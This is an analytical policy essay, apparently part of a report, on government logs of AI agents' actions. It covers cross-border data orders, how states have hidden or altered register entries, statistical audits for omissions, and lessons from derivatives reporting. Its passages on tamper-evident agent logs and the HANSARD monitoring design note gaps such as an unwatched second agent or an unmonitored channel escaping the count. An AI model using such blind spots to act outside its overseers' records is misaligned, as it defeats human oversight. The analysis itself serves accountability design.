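But a company that holds the logs can also resist for bad reasons. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Their lawyers alleged that it had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its data. If a deployer similarly misled a safety regulator about its agents' mistakes, the regulator could find out only if it had an independent copy of the log or a way to inspect the company's systems.

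### When phone records stayed with the phone companies

US telephone records come close to a natural experiment on this question, because the NSA first held them in bulk and later had to request them from the companies.

Until 2015, the agency collected nearly all the call records of certain phone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start a search only from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300 such numbers.

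The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden's leaks. Its chairman presented the results to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The Board found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Two of the five members opposed ending the programme, partly because they thought this test of its value was too narrow.

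The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 stopped the NSA's bulk collection of call records. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) explains that after that, the NSA could get these records from the companies only in limited ways and under an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. An order let it collect the records of a suspect's number and then those of every number that had been in contact with it.

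In 2018 the NSA still received more than 434 million records for 11 targets, or about 39 million per target, according to the trade magazine FCW. Some of the records were duplicates. A taxi company among a suspect's contacts inflates the total, and a big online shop would do much the same in an agent log. A law that leaves logs with companies therefore also needs to limit how far one order can reach.

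Greg Nojeim, a civil liberties lawyer, told FCW that mistakes could multiply too, since one wrong record at the first step could bring in a huge number of wrong ones at the second. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records it had received under the new law, because some companies had sent records the agency had no right to hold. It suspended the programme early the next year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes the agency as citing the programme's "relative intelligence value", its cost, and problems with compliance and the accuracy of the data. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* says that the NSA had also taken the collection equipment out of service by the time the Board finished its second review.

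The new programme cost about $100 million. It contributed to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation.

The Board's evidence suggests that the NSA lost little when it gave up its bulk collection, which weakens the claim that a government must hold everyone's records to catch a few dangerous people. Orders to companies also produced little and caused serious technical trouble, so the evidence does not show that they work well. The comparison is also imperfect, because the law changed the approval process as well as who held the records, and people were moving from ordinary calls to encrypted apps.

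Agent logs might also be more useful than phone records. Terrorist plots are rare, but a medicines regulator could be looking for thousands of faulty orders, and patterns in a full log would help it find them. Some of the NSA's data problems arose because it relied on records that phone companies kept for business purposes. A law could require agent logs to follow a common format from the start, whoever kept them.

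### Orders that cross borders

In the original example, the patient lives in country B and the deployer is in country A. Traditionally, B's prosecutors would ask A's government for help, and a court in A would then order the company to produce the record. This process, called mutual legal assistance, takes an average of ten months, according to the European Commission. The US and the EU have both created faster routes.

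The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Police still need the usual warrant or other order. The act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel an order if the user is neither American nor resident in the US and complying would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with Washington. For other conflicts with foreign law, the provider has to rely on general legal arguments about respecting that law.

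Those agreements let each country's authorities send orders about serious crime directly to companies in the other. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. In roughly the first two years, Britain sent more than 20,000 requests to US companies and the US sent 63 to British ones, according to the US Justice Department. Most big providers are American, so a country like Britain gains far more access from an agreement than the US does. A country without an agreement still has to use the slow route for most content.

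The EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply on 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order straight to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for not complying. Prosecutors can order basic subscriber details for any crime. For content and most records of communications, a judge must approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many of these cases, the provider's home country is also notified and can block the order.

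The regulation covers communications services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations might qualify more easily than an agent that only shops, and courts may have to decide which services qualify. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, and in a policy adopted in January 2026 it told authorities elsewhere to go through Ireland's legal process. If the regulation covers OpenAI, a French judge can now write to the company directly.

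Neither law would help B's medicines regulator find out how many of last month's orders went wrong, because the EU orders and the US agreements are for criminal investigations. The regulator would need a law requiring deployers to report routinely, and a way to enforce it against a company abroad. The regulator's need is a better argument for a reporting duty than that of the police, who already have other ways to get a suspect's records.

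If B ran its own log, it would matter who owned the servers. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened. Storing the data in France would not prevent it, because the CLOUD Act applies to whatever data the company controls. If B's ministry rented space from an American cloud company, a US court could order that company to produce the log, and one order might then reach records that would otherwise be spread across many deployers. B could encrypt the entries and keep the keys, but its officials would then have to search the log on machines whose contents the cloud company could not read.

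## Could a government leave out or change entries without being caught?

A government could usually leave an event out of the log without being caught, as long as everyone who knew about it kept quiet. Secretly deleting or changing an existing entry is harder, because anyone who saved an earlier root of the log's hash tree can prove that the log no longer matches it. But proving that a government changed a record does not always get the change reversed. In Russia, activists proved that the state had replaced names in its property register, and the Supreme Court let the change stand.

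### Five ways to make an entry disappear

Suppose the medicines regulator in country B runs the log, and a minister wants nobody to find the medicine order because a relative placed it. The regulator could do five different things:

| Act | What would expose it | Would exposure undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the order | The pharmacy's own record of the sale, or a gap if the order already had a number | The regulator could add a late entry, which would come after newer ones |
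| Delete the entry | A receipt for an entry that the regulator can no longer prove is there, or a consistency proof that fails | Only if someone outside kept the content |
| Alter the entry | An outside copy that still matches the old root | The copy shows the original, but the regulator may refuse to restore it |
| Hide the entry under a legal exemption | The law reveals the exemption, though not what it covers | Only if a court or the legislature ends the exemption |
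| Close the log | Everyone notices | Copies preserve old entries, but nobody records new ones |

An outsider who saved a root can prove that the regulator deleted something but can't tell what it was, because the root is only a short string. The deleted order can be recovered only if someone kept a copy of it.

### Russia's renamed property owners

Anyone could once pay Rosreestr, the Russian state agency that keeps the property register, for an extract naming a building's owner. In October 2015, such an extract listed Artyom Chaika, a son of the prosecutor general, as the owner of a 2,000-square-metre house outside Moscow. When the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and his team checked again in 2016, the register had replaced Artyom's name with "LSDU3" and his brother Igor's with "YFYAU9".

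Navalny's team had ordered extracts for years, so it could publish versions from before and after the change. Rosreestr had also given each brother a single code for all his property. The old extract for the house showed who LSDU3 was, so anyone could see that he also owned the land and the garage.

RFE/RL's *Navalny Activists* reported that other listings had begun to disappear late the year before, while Russia's main security agency was pushing for a law to restrict access. Navalny sued, but in October 2017 a panel of the Supreme Court ruled that Rosreestr could withhold owners' names because it was subject to personal data laws, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Supreme Court says monster/robot/gibberish names are okay in state registration records* (2017). Meduza's *Russia's property registry hid data on real estate* (2020) reports that the codes were later replaced by the words "Value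 Missing".

Rosreestr also changed entries about the past. Vladimir Putin's family owned a flat in St Petersburg in the 1990s. In 2019 a Russian newspaper found that the register now listed a couple named Sergeyev-Gradsky and their two daughters as the owners for exactly the same period, according to Meduza's *Russia's property registry retroactively changed the Putin family's names to ‘Sergeyev-Gradsky’* (2019).

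When Rosreestr replaces a name with a code, readers can see that it is withholding the name, but a false name looks like an ordinary entry. A tamper-evident log could let readers detect the false name. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes hashing each field of a record separately, together with a secret random number. The operator could then withhold the owner's name and still prove that the other fields match the log. If the operator supplied a false name, its hash would not match the one already in the log.

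That would have exposed the Sergeyev-Gradsky entry to anyone who checked it, but it would not have changed the court's ruling. Since 1 March 2023, a law has required outsiders to get an owner's consent to learn who owns a property. Its official purpose is to protect personal data, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *Personal data of individuals will be removed from extracts regarding real estate*. The law protects millions of ordinary owners from strangers, so the privacy argument has some merit. But it also blocks a source that journalists had used to trace the wealth of Russia's elites, as The Moscow Times reported in *Law Hiding Russian Real Estate Ownership Data Comes Into Force* (2023).

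Navalny's team could catch the changes because anyone could then order extracts from the register. Outsiders could not do this with a confidential agent log, so only the parties to each action would have anything to compare.

### China's missing judgments

The Supreme People's Court has required Chinese courts to upload their judgments to a public website, China Judgments Online, since 2014. The number published fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million in 2023 (as of late December).

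According to Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), the court said that employers had rejected job applicants because of old labour disputes, that companies had lost loans over published lawsuits, and that criminals were collecting judgments to use for extortion. It also complained that the site was hard to search. At the same time, the court was building a complete database of judgments that only court staff could use, so the state would keep access to all of them while the public saw fewer.

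Courts also took down judgments they had already published. Xie reported in the *South China Morning Post* that about 11 million of more than 117 million had gone offline, including every death penalty verdict issued by the Supreme People's Court. A notice on the site attributed this to a "migration".

In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) identified deleted criminal cases by comparing the site with their own copy of the 42 million cases that courts had made public from January 2014 to early September 2018. Many of the deleted cases were routine. The researchers describe a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few awkward cases lead officials to remove everything about that type of crime. They suggest several overlapping motives, from protecting the courts' image to preventing copycat crimes.

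A copy of the site is no use for finding judgments that courts never uploaded. For those, Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, describe a method based on case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in the order it receives them, so missing numbers point to missing judgments. The China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, a web page about the same project, gives an example in which the public can see seven cases:

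1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11

Numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 are missing. There may also be cases after 11, so the method adds the average gap to the highest number. Four missing cases spread over seven visible ones give an average gap of 4/7, so the estimate is 11 + 4/7 ≈ 11.6, or about 12 cases in all. Allied statisticians used the same reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks.

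Using this method, the team estimated that courts published about 68% of their criminal cases from 2013 to 2018, 57% of administrative cases, which often pit citizens against government agencies, and 40% of civil cases. The team checked its estimates against 110 known totals from court reports and internal statistics. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for the others. Safeguard Defenders' *China's missing verdicts* instead compares the published verdicts with the totals that courts report to China's legislature.

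Case numbers work well here because a court assigns them before anyone knows how embarrassing the judgment will be. A court can still defeat the method by hiding the numbers. Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) includes a complaint that concealing case numbers and judges' names makes rulings hard to trace.

According to Wu and Yang, uploads have partly recovered since 2024. Legal scholars had protested publicly, but it is unclear whether their protests contributed to the recovery. They had some leverage because the court had promised openness and boasted about the site. Critics of a government that had always kept its agent log confidential would have no such promise to point to.

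### The US police database that closed

The US Justice Department launched the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database on 18 December 2023 to stop federal officers who had lost a job over misconduct from quietly joining another agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Deactivates the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* (2025) reports that the database held records of 4,790 incidents involving 4,011 of the roughly 148,000 officers in the 94 participating agencies. In the first eight months of 2024, agencies searched it 9,985 times, and 25 searches turned up an applicant with a record at another agency.

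President Biden had created the database by executive order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although he had proposed such a database in 2020. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* page now states that agencies can no longer search the database or add to it because the order was revoked. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14148 rescinds executive order that established a database*, the Washington Post described the revocation as part of an effort to reduce the size and cost of the government.

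The government announced this closure, so a hash tree or a witness would have revealed nothing new. Part of the data survived because The Appeal, a news site, had obtained a copy through a freedom of information request before the database went offline. Journalists could use the copy to report that more than 75% of the incidents came from the Bureau of Prisons and Customs and Border Protection. However, the copy had no names, so an agency could not use it to check an applicant. Removing names from outside copies protects people's privacy but makes the copies less useful if the original disappears.

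The watchdog group CREW later argued in *Shutting down the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* that the department appeared to have broken a law requiring agencies to tell the National Archives before deleting federal records. In September 2026, four organisations sued the department because it had not produced documents about the shutdown after more than ten months.

An agent log set up by executive order would be just as easy to close. If a statute created the log, a president would need Congress to repeal the law, though a government could still withhold the money or staff needed to run it. Closing an agent log might also attract more opposition, because companies would have built their systems around it.

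Even while the database was running, nobody could tell from it whether an agency had no misconduct or had failed to report it. Forty of the 94 agencies reported no qualifying incidents, though some of them may be small and well behaved.

### The closed part of the EU database

The EU's AI Act will keep entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control out of the public part of its high-risk AI database. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 131*, only the European Commission and national market surveillance authorities may see the closed section, and each authority sees only its own country's part.

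The official reason is security. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database refers to "security-relevant areas". A description of how border police screen travellers could help a smuggler avoid detection. While EU governments were negotiating the act in 2022, a draft also exempted the "sensitive operational data" of police forces from several other duties. Statewatch objected in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* that the phrase was undefined and might cover the algorithms as well as the data.

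The closed section also holds less information. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* lists 13 items for providers. Providers of police and migration systems fill in only seven, according to the current text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 49* page. They leave out the description of the data the system uses and how it works. Police forces and migration offices that use these systems leave out the summaries of their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

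So even if a future government opened the closed section to the public, those fields would be empty. A law on agent logs could avoid this by requiring police agents to submit full entries, which would be sealed for a fixed number of years. The operator would publish only the hash of each sealed entry. The public could then count the sealed entries, and a court could later check that nobody had changed them.

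Counting sealed entries is also risky, because a sudden burst of them might warn a suspect that the police were preparing a raid. Reilly's remedy for a similar problem in company registers is to add entries in batches on a fixed schedule.

Although the EU database lists AI systems rather than their actions, police and intelligence agencies would probably ask for a similar exemption from an agent log. The actions of their AI agents may be the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

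### How many receipts would reveal a gap?

Even without an exemption, an official might not enter an action in the log. Hash trees cannot reveal such an omission. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident agent log, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

An auditor could look for gaps by collecting receipts from the public and asking the operator for an inclusion proof for each. Suppose 0.1% of the entries are missing at random. Each receipt then has a 99.9% chance of matching an entry that is still there. With 3,000 random receipts, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

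1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The auditor would therefore find a missing entry about 95% of the time, whether the log holds ten million entries or ten billion. With only 300 receipts, the chance falls to about 26%. If just one entry in a million were missing, the auditor would need about three million receipts for a 95% chance.

This works for crashed servers and careless companies, whose missing entries are spread among all kinds of users, but it fails if the state hides its own actions. Suppose the interior ministry in country B uses agents to buy people's location histories from a data broker. The log should contain 100 million entries, but it omits 100,000 of these purchases, again 0.1%. The auditor collects 3,000 receipts from patients, pharmacies and shops, and every one matches an entry in the log. The ministry has no reason to hand over its own receipts, and neither does the broker, which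 does not want to lose a customer. The auditor therefore has no chance of finding the gap, even with three million receipts from the same sources.

A few of the insiders might submit their receipts. If people with receipts for missing entries are a hundredth as likely to submit them as everyone else, only about one submitted receipt in 100,000 will reveal a gap. With 3,000 receipts, the auditor would have about a 3% chance of finding a gap, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

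But if the ministry never submits its purchases, there will be no receipts for them, and the only outside evidence will be the broker's invoices.

A government that omits many entries runs a larger risk of a leak. If each of 100,000 omissions had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking, at least one would almost certainly leak. With 50 omissions, the chance of any leak would be only 0.5%. In practice the leaks would not be independent, because a single secrecy law or loyal supplier could keep everyone silent. The omissions least likely to leak are therefore a handful of sensitive actions known to very few people.

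### What the other party can prove

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why one leak can settle the matter but a clean audit cannot. Suppose the ministry claims that the log contains every purchase its agents made in March. An auditor could reach three verdicts:

- One authenticated invoice for a March purchase that is not in the log contradicts the claim, even if many other records are missing.
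- To support the claim, the auditor needs a separate record that every purchase had to pass through, and must match all of its entries with the log.
- Without such a record, the claim is undecidable.

Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that nobody can support a claim like this without an independent record, because the log would look the same however many purchases the ministry had left out.

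The independent record of a company's emails might be the mail server that every message must pass through. A state has fewer independent records to check against. Treasury payment records would show the ministry's purchases, but they belong to the same government. An auditor with legal powers could demand the broker's invoices instead of waiting for volunteers, which would solve the sampling problem for any supplier the auditor knew about. The value of that audit would depend largely on whether the auditor was independent of the ministry. If the supplier were abroad, another country's log might contain the purchase.

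In Figuera's design, the service that receives an action signs the record, which would give the broker a standard way to keep evidence. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent uses is honest, and accepts that his system cannot detect anything they all fabricate together. The system works better the more independent services an agent deals with, so a ministry with one loyal supplier is close to the worst case.

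His design also lets an agent's authorisation name several logs. Outsiders could still count the broker's encrypted receipts if these went to a log outside the government's control. If the broker signed 5,000 receipts in March but the state log contained only 3,000 entries for that broker, someone would have to explain the difference.

### Numbering and signed statements

Numbering can help too, if each agent's actions get consecutive numbers before anyone decides what to report. If the ministry's agent submits actions 56 and 58, the public can see that 57 is missing without knowing what it was.

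*HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, uses small monitoring programs to number the entries. The programs watch five points that an agent must pass through to act, including its calls to an AI model, its use of tools and its messages to other agents. Each program keeps its own count and signs entries with a key in protected hardware, so the agent cannot skip a number. The design cannot detect activity on a channel that no program watches. A ministry could therefore run a second agent outside the system without leaving a gap, because that agent's actions would never be numbered.

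Reilly proposes a different safeguard for companies' registers of their AI systems, a signed "completeness attestation", which companies should publish at least every three months. It states what the register covers, how the company looked for anything missing, what gaps it knows about, how many systems are registered and which office vouches for all this. Reilly's standard does not cover records of individual actions, but the idea would adapt easily. The regulator in B might sign a statement like this:

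| Item | Statement for January to March |
|---|---|
| Scope | Prescription medicines that agents ordered for residents of B |
| How the regulator looked for omissions | Matched entries against sales reports from pharmacies in B |
| Known gaps | Foreign pharmacies; agents that people run at home; the security services |
| Number of entries | 4,200,000 |
| Office responsible | Head of the regulator's records division |

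An attestation does not detect omissions, as Reilly admits, but it does make a discovered omission harder to excuse. If a pharmacy in B later produced a receipt for a February order missing from the log, the head of the records division could not claim that the log had never been meant to include it. Reilly would treat the attestation as weak evidence of completeness if the regulator had relied only on what deployers chose to report.

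The line about known gaps would be awkward for a government with something to hide. It could admit that the log leaves out the security services, and the public would then know where to direct its questions. Or it could have a named official sign a statement that the log has no such gap, which a single leaked invoice could disprove.

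## What happens if every country demands its own log?

If every country ran its own log, one purchase could appear in several government databases, and officials would still miss many entries they needed. Companies would have to report the same action more than once, and some would face one country's law that requires them to send an entry and another's that forbids it. Financial regulators had a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, when they set up separate databases of derivatives, a type of financial contract, and then spent much of the next decade trying to make the databases work together.

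### The case for a national log

B's medicines regulator is responsible for what B's residents take, including the patient in the running example. But the company that runs the agent is in A and the pharmacy is in C. If the only log is in A, B's regulator can check the order only on terms that A's government sets, and a court in A settles any dispute. CLOUD Act agreements and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation would not help, because they cover only criminal investigations.

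The patient can also vote and sue in their home country, B, but has little influence over how A's officials use the entry.

India used a similar argument for payments. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India, because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access". Lawyers call this data localisation. When Mastercard did not comply, the bank barred it from signing up new Indian customers from July 2021 to June 2022. India's market was too big for Mastercard to leave, but a small country that made the same demand of an agent company might lose the service.

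Access to foreign systems can also end suddenly. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other Microsoft services, although neither India nor the US had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A regulator whose log ran on a foreign company's servers could lose access in the same way, probably when relations between the two countries were already bad.

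Storing the log domestically does not guarantee control, since a US court could still order an American cloud company to hand over entries that country B's ministry stored with it. Domestic storage also helps bad governments as much as good ones. Russia's messaging rules, for example, keep users' communications in the country, where its security agencies can easily access them.

### One order, four logs

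Suppose all four countries in the example pass laws of their own:

| Country | Who must report | What the entry must include | Retention | Who can search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the deployer | The company | The patient's account number | 2 years | The consumer agency, with a court order |
| B, home of the patient | The company and the pharmacy | The patient's health insurance number and the medicine | 10 years | The medicines regulator |
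| C, home of the pharmacy | The pharmacy | The prescription number, medicine and dose | 5 years | The medicines regulator and the tax office |
| D, home of the data centre | The company and the compute provider | The pharmacy's name and network address | 6 months | The police, without a court order |

One purchase now produces six reports. The company files three of them, each with different fields, and has to ask the patient for a health insurance number it would not otherwise need.

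The patient's data is subject to the longest retention period and the weakest access rule of the four. A's court-order requirement protects the patient very little if D's police can look up the pharmacy's name whenever they like. More copies also give hackers more targets. If each log had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach among the four would be 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

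Country D has the weakest claim, because nobody there ordered, sold or took the medicine. The company could also avoid D's law by renting servers elsewhere. Governments could cut much of the duplication by agreeing that a server's location alone does not justify a reporting duty.

Even then, the order would not appear in B's own log if the patient ran the agent at home and the pharmacy in C ignored B's law.

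### When one law demands an entry and another forbids sending it

Suppose C is Germany and B is outside the EU. B's law orders the pharmacy to report every sale to a resident of B. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the pharmacy's records wherever its customers live, so the pharmacy has to pass two tests before it can send the entry:

- It needs a legal basis for disclosing the data. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so B's statute is not enough by itself.
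- It needs a ground for sending the data outside the EU. The simplest is a European Commission decision that B protects personal data adequately. Without one, the pharmacy needs binding safeguards or a narrow exception, such as an important public interest that EU or German law recognises.

Stricter conditions also apply because the order reveals something about the patient's health. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or regulator's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

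Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the transfer rules. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was as well protected there as in the EU.

Chinese law creates a similar conflict. Suppose the company in A is Chinese and stores its agents' records in China. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, prohibit it from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. A medicines regulator that can investigate and fine companies might well count as a law enforcement body.

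China loosened its general rules on data exports in March 2024, and companies no longer need a government security assessment to export the personal data that a cross-border purchase requires. An agent in China can therefore send a customer's address to a pharmacy abroad. But delivering the medicine doesn't require sending a second copy to a foreign regulator, and the approval rule would still apply to that copy.

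A company facing two such laws can break one, stop serving B, or ask for permission and wait. B's regulator could resolve the conflict by accepting the entry without the patient's name, an approach derivatives regulators have tried.

### How derivatives reporting split up

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks arrange many derivatives privately, so when large firms began to fail in 2008, regulators could not see who owed what to whom. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, agreed that firms should report all these private contracts to trade repositories, which are databases that regulators can consult.

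The leaders did not create a single repository. By September 2014, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, counted 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions that were operating or had announced plans to operate (FSB 2014). The repositories had different requirements, which made their data very hard to combine or compare, according to the FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015).

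Regulators also struggled to get access to each other's data. In 2015 the FSB found only a few cases in which a foreign regulator could search a repository directly. In theory, many countries would share data through their own regulator, but the FSB found no working example.

Some of the conditions were hard to meet. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) describes a US rule that required foreign regulators to promise to cover the costs of any lawsuit over the data before they received it. The rule particularly affected Canada, which relied entirely on repositories in the US, until Congress repealed it in 2015. The EU required an international treaty before it would give direct access to regulators from a country with its own repository, and no such regulator applied on those terms.

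A country that gave up its own agent log because a neighbour promised access could face the same trouble. The promise would need to specify who can search, how quickly, and who pays.

### Reports without names

Bank secrecy and privacy laws prevented some firms from naming the other party to a trade when they reported it abroad. According to Markets Media's *Legal barriers hinder trade reporting data*, the FSB found possible barriers or open questions in 16 jurisdictions for reports under foreign rules and in 13 for reports under domestic rules.

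Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the US derivatives regulator responded by letting firms leave the name out in some cases, a practice called masking. The FSB found that by 2018 regulators typically put the share of masked trades at 5% or less, though it reached 11% by value for equity derivatives at one repository.

Which names a regulator could see depended on where it was. One firm named its clients in Austria, France and Luxembourg in reports to EU repositories, but hid their names when it reported under the rules of those five jurisdictions. Firms also told the FSB that, because of laws in 54 jurisdictions, they had masked names in reports under EU rules, which don't allow masking. The EU authorities had reported that there was no masking.

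The FSB wanted its members to remove the barriers by June 2018. By September, all but three of the 25 had done so. Mexico's secrecy law still blocked some reports even if the client agreed, and Saudi Arabia required its central bank's approval. The Chinese authorities told the FSB there was no barrier, but some firms disagreed.

In many countries the solution was standing consent, where a client agrees once to all future reports. Some governments and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) refused. Reports that masked clients' names could also stay masked after the law changed. South Korea considered it impossible to add the names later, for privacy reasons.

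A deployer could easily obtain standing consent from an agent's users by including it in the terms of service. But a patient who needs the agent could hardly refuse, so their consent would protect the company from lawsuits more than it would protect the patient. It might also be invalid under EU law, which requires consent to be freely given.

### How often did the two sides' reports match?

The EU makes both parties to a derivative report it, so its data show how well two accounts of one event fit together. The repositories first pair the reports, which means finding both sides of the same trade. Then they match them, which means checking that the details agree. The published figures mix the two:

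| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of the system | Swap trades whose reports matched properly | 40% |
| 2020 | Open derivatives with no paired report | About 47%, or 20 million |
| Mid-2024 | Unpaired reports | About 30% |
| End of 2025 | Unpaired reports | About 10–12% |

The first figure comes from FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* and became public only after a freedom of information request. A-Team Insight reported the second. The last two are from the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. Paired reports can still give different prices, so the share that fully matched at the end of 2025 must have been lower than the share that paired.

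Much of the improvement came from common identifiers and formats. In 2014 the FSB had called three codes critical to any plan for combining the data:

- A Legal Entity Identifier stands for a company.
- A Unique Product Identifier stands for a type of contract.
- A Unique Transaction Identifier stands for a single trade. One party creates it and shares it with the other, and both put it in their reports, so a computer can pair the reports without guessing from the date and the price.

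The EU added the product identifier and a single file format in 2024, ten years after the FSB's report. ESMA considers standardisation a key driver of the improvement. National regulators also pressed firms to correct their data, so the improvement was not due only to the codes and the format.

A shared format fixes only some errors. According to S&P Global (2025), repositories were rejecting 0.0047% of files because of format faults by the end of February 2025. But ten months later, roughly one report in nine still had no corresponding report.

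Errors that cross a border are particularly hard to correct. In one exercise, ESMA asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, firms had cut the number of faulty records by at least half for 149 of them. But if a French bank and a German bank report different numbers of trades with each other, neither country's regulator can tell at first which bank is wrong, so both have to investigate.

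All of this happened under one EU law with one file format. If the company reported the medicine order under country A's law and the pharmacy reported it under country C's, the failure rate would probably be higher.

### What duplicate reporting costs

Firms spend an estimated €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year on three overlapping EU reporting regimes, according to ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026). The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey. The main causes of the expense are frequent rule changes on different timetables, duplicate reports and reconciling the two sides' versions of a transaction. Data volume contributes less, which fits the finding from the US Consolidated Audit Trail that storing an entry is cheap.

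ESMA recommends a single framework in which firms report each trade once for all three purposes. It estimates that this would reduce annual costs by 22–24% and pay for itself in three to four years. ESMA wants to remove overlap between EU laws, not between national databases, but a company that had to report its agents' actions to A, B and D would face the same problems, with no common legislature to solve them.

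ESMA does not want to abolish the second report altogether, because comparing two independent accounts reveals errors that would go unnoticed in one. However, ESMA would let banks report for both sides when the customer is a non-financial company. Such companies make up about 55% of those required to report but account for less than 10% of trades. A large deployer could similarly report for a small pharmacy, which would save the pharmacy money but remove its independent account.

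### Which parts would work for agents?

A transaction identifier would suit agents well. The pharmacy could create a number when it accepts the order and send it to the agent with the confirmation. The company and the pharmacy would both include the number in their reports, so officials could find both accounts of the order. They could not tell from the number which account was right.

An identifier for the parties would be much more dangerous. A worldwide code makes a bank's trades easy to add up, but the same kind of code for a patient would let any government with access to the logs collect everything the patient's agents had done in every country. A new pseudonym for each order would be safer, though regulators could no longer tell that one person was buying the same restricted drug in four countries.

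Agent logs could also cover far more people than derivatives reporting does. ESMA's presentation of its data report counted 184,000 parties reporting derivatives in 2025. Most are companies, which can hire specialists to correct rejected reports. Agents could have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom would never know that an entry about them was wrong.

### One log, mutual recognition or a shared format?

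In 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) compared three ways to combine the world's derivatives data. The first was a central database holding a copy of everything. The second would leave the data in the repositories and add a central index so that regulators could search them as one. In the third, each regulator would collect raw data from each repository itself. The FSB strongly preferred the first two, but only the third was available, and in 2018 regulators were still arranging access country by country.

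A single international log of agent activity would end the duplicate reports. It would also be one of the most revealing databases in the world, and governments would have to agree on who runs it, which courts supervise it and what happens when a member misuses it. An index of national logs would be less intrusive, but if it could find a patient's orders in four countries, it would still reveal that those orders exist.

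Even the EU, which has a common legislature and a common top court, has not settled this question for finance. ESMA describes three models, ranging from national collection and storage to a single EU hub, but has not yet recommended one.

Under mutual recognition, B would accept A's log instead of requiring its own. The company would report once, and A would give B's regulator access. This would save the most work where two countries trust each other and want similar fields. It becomes cumbersome with many countries, because covering every pair of n countries takes n(n − 1)/2 separate agreements, or 300 for the FSB's 25 members. A joint agreement signed by all 25 would avoid this, if they could agree on the text.

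An arrangement to share logs can also collapse in a dispute. More than 100 jurisdictions send each other data on foreigners' bank accounts every year in a common format. In September 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland suspended its exchange with Russia. Suspending access to logs would be more serious because a regulator tracing a dangerous batch of medicine would need the data more urgently than anyone needs bank balances.

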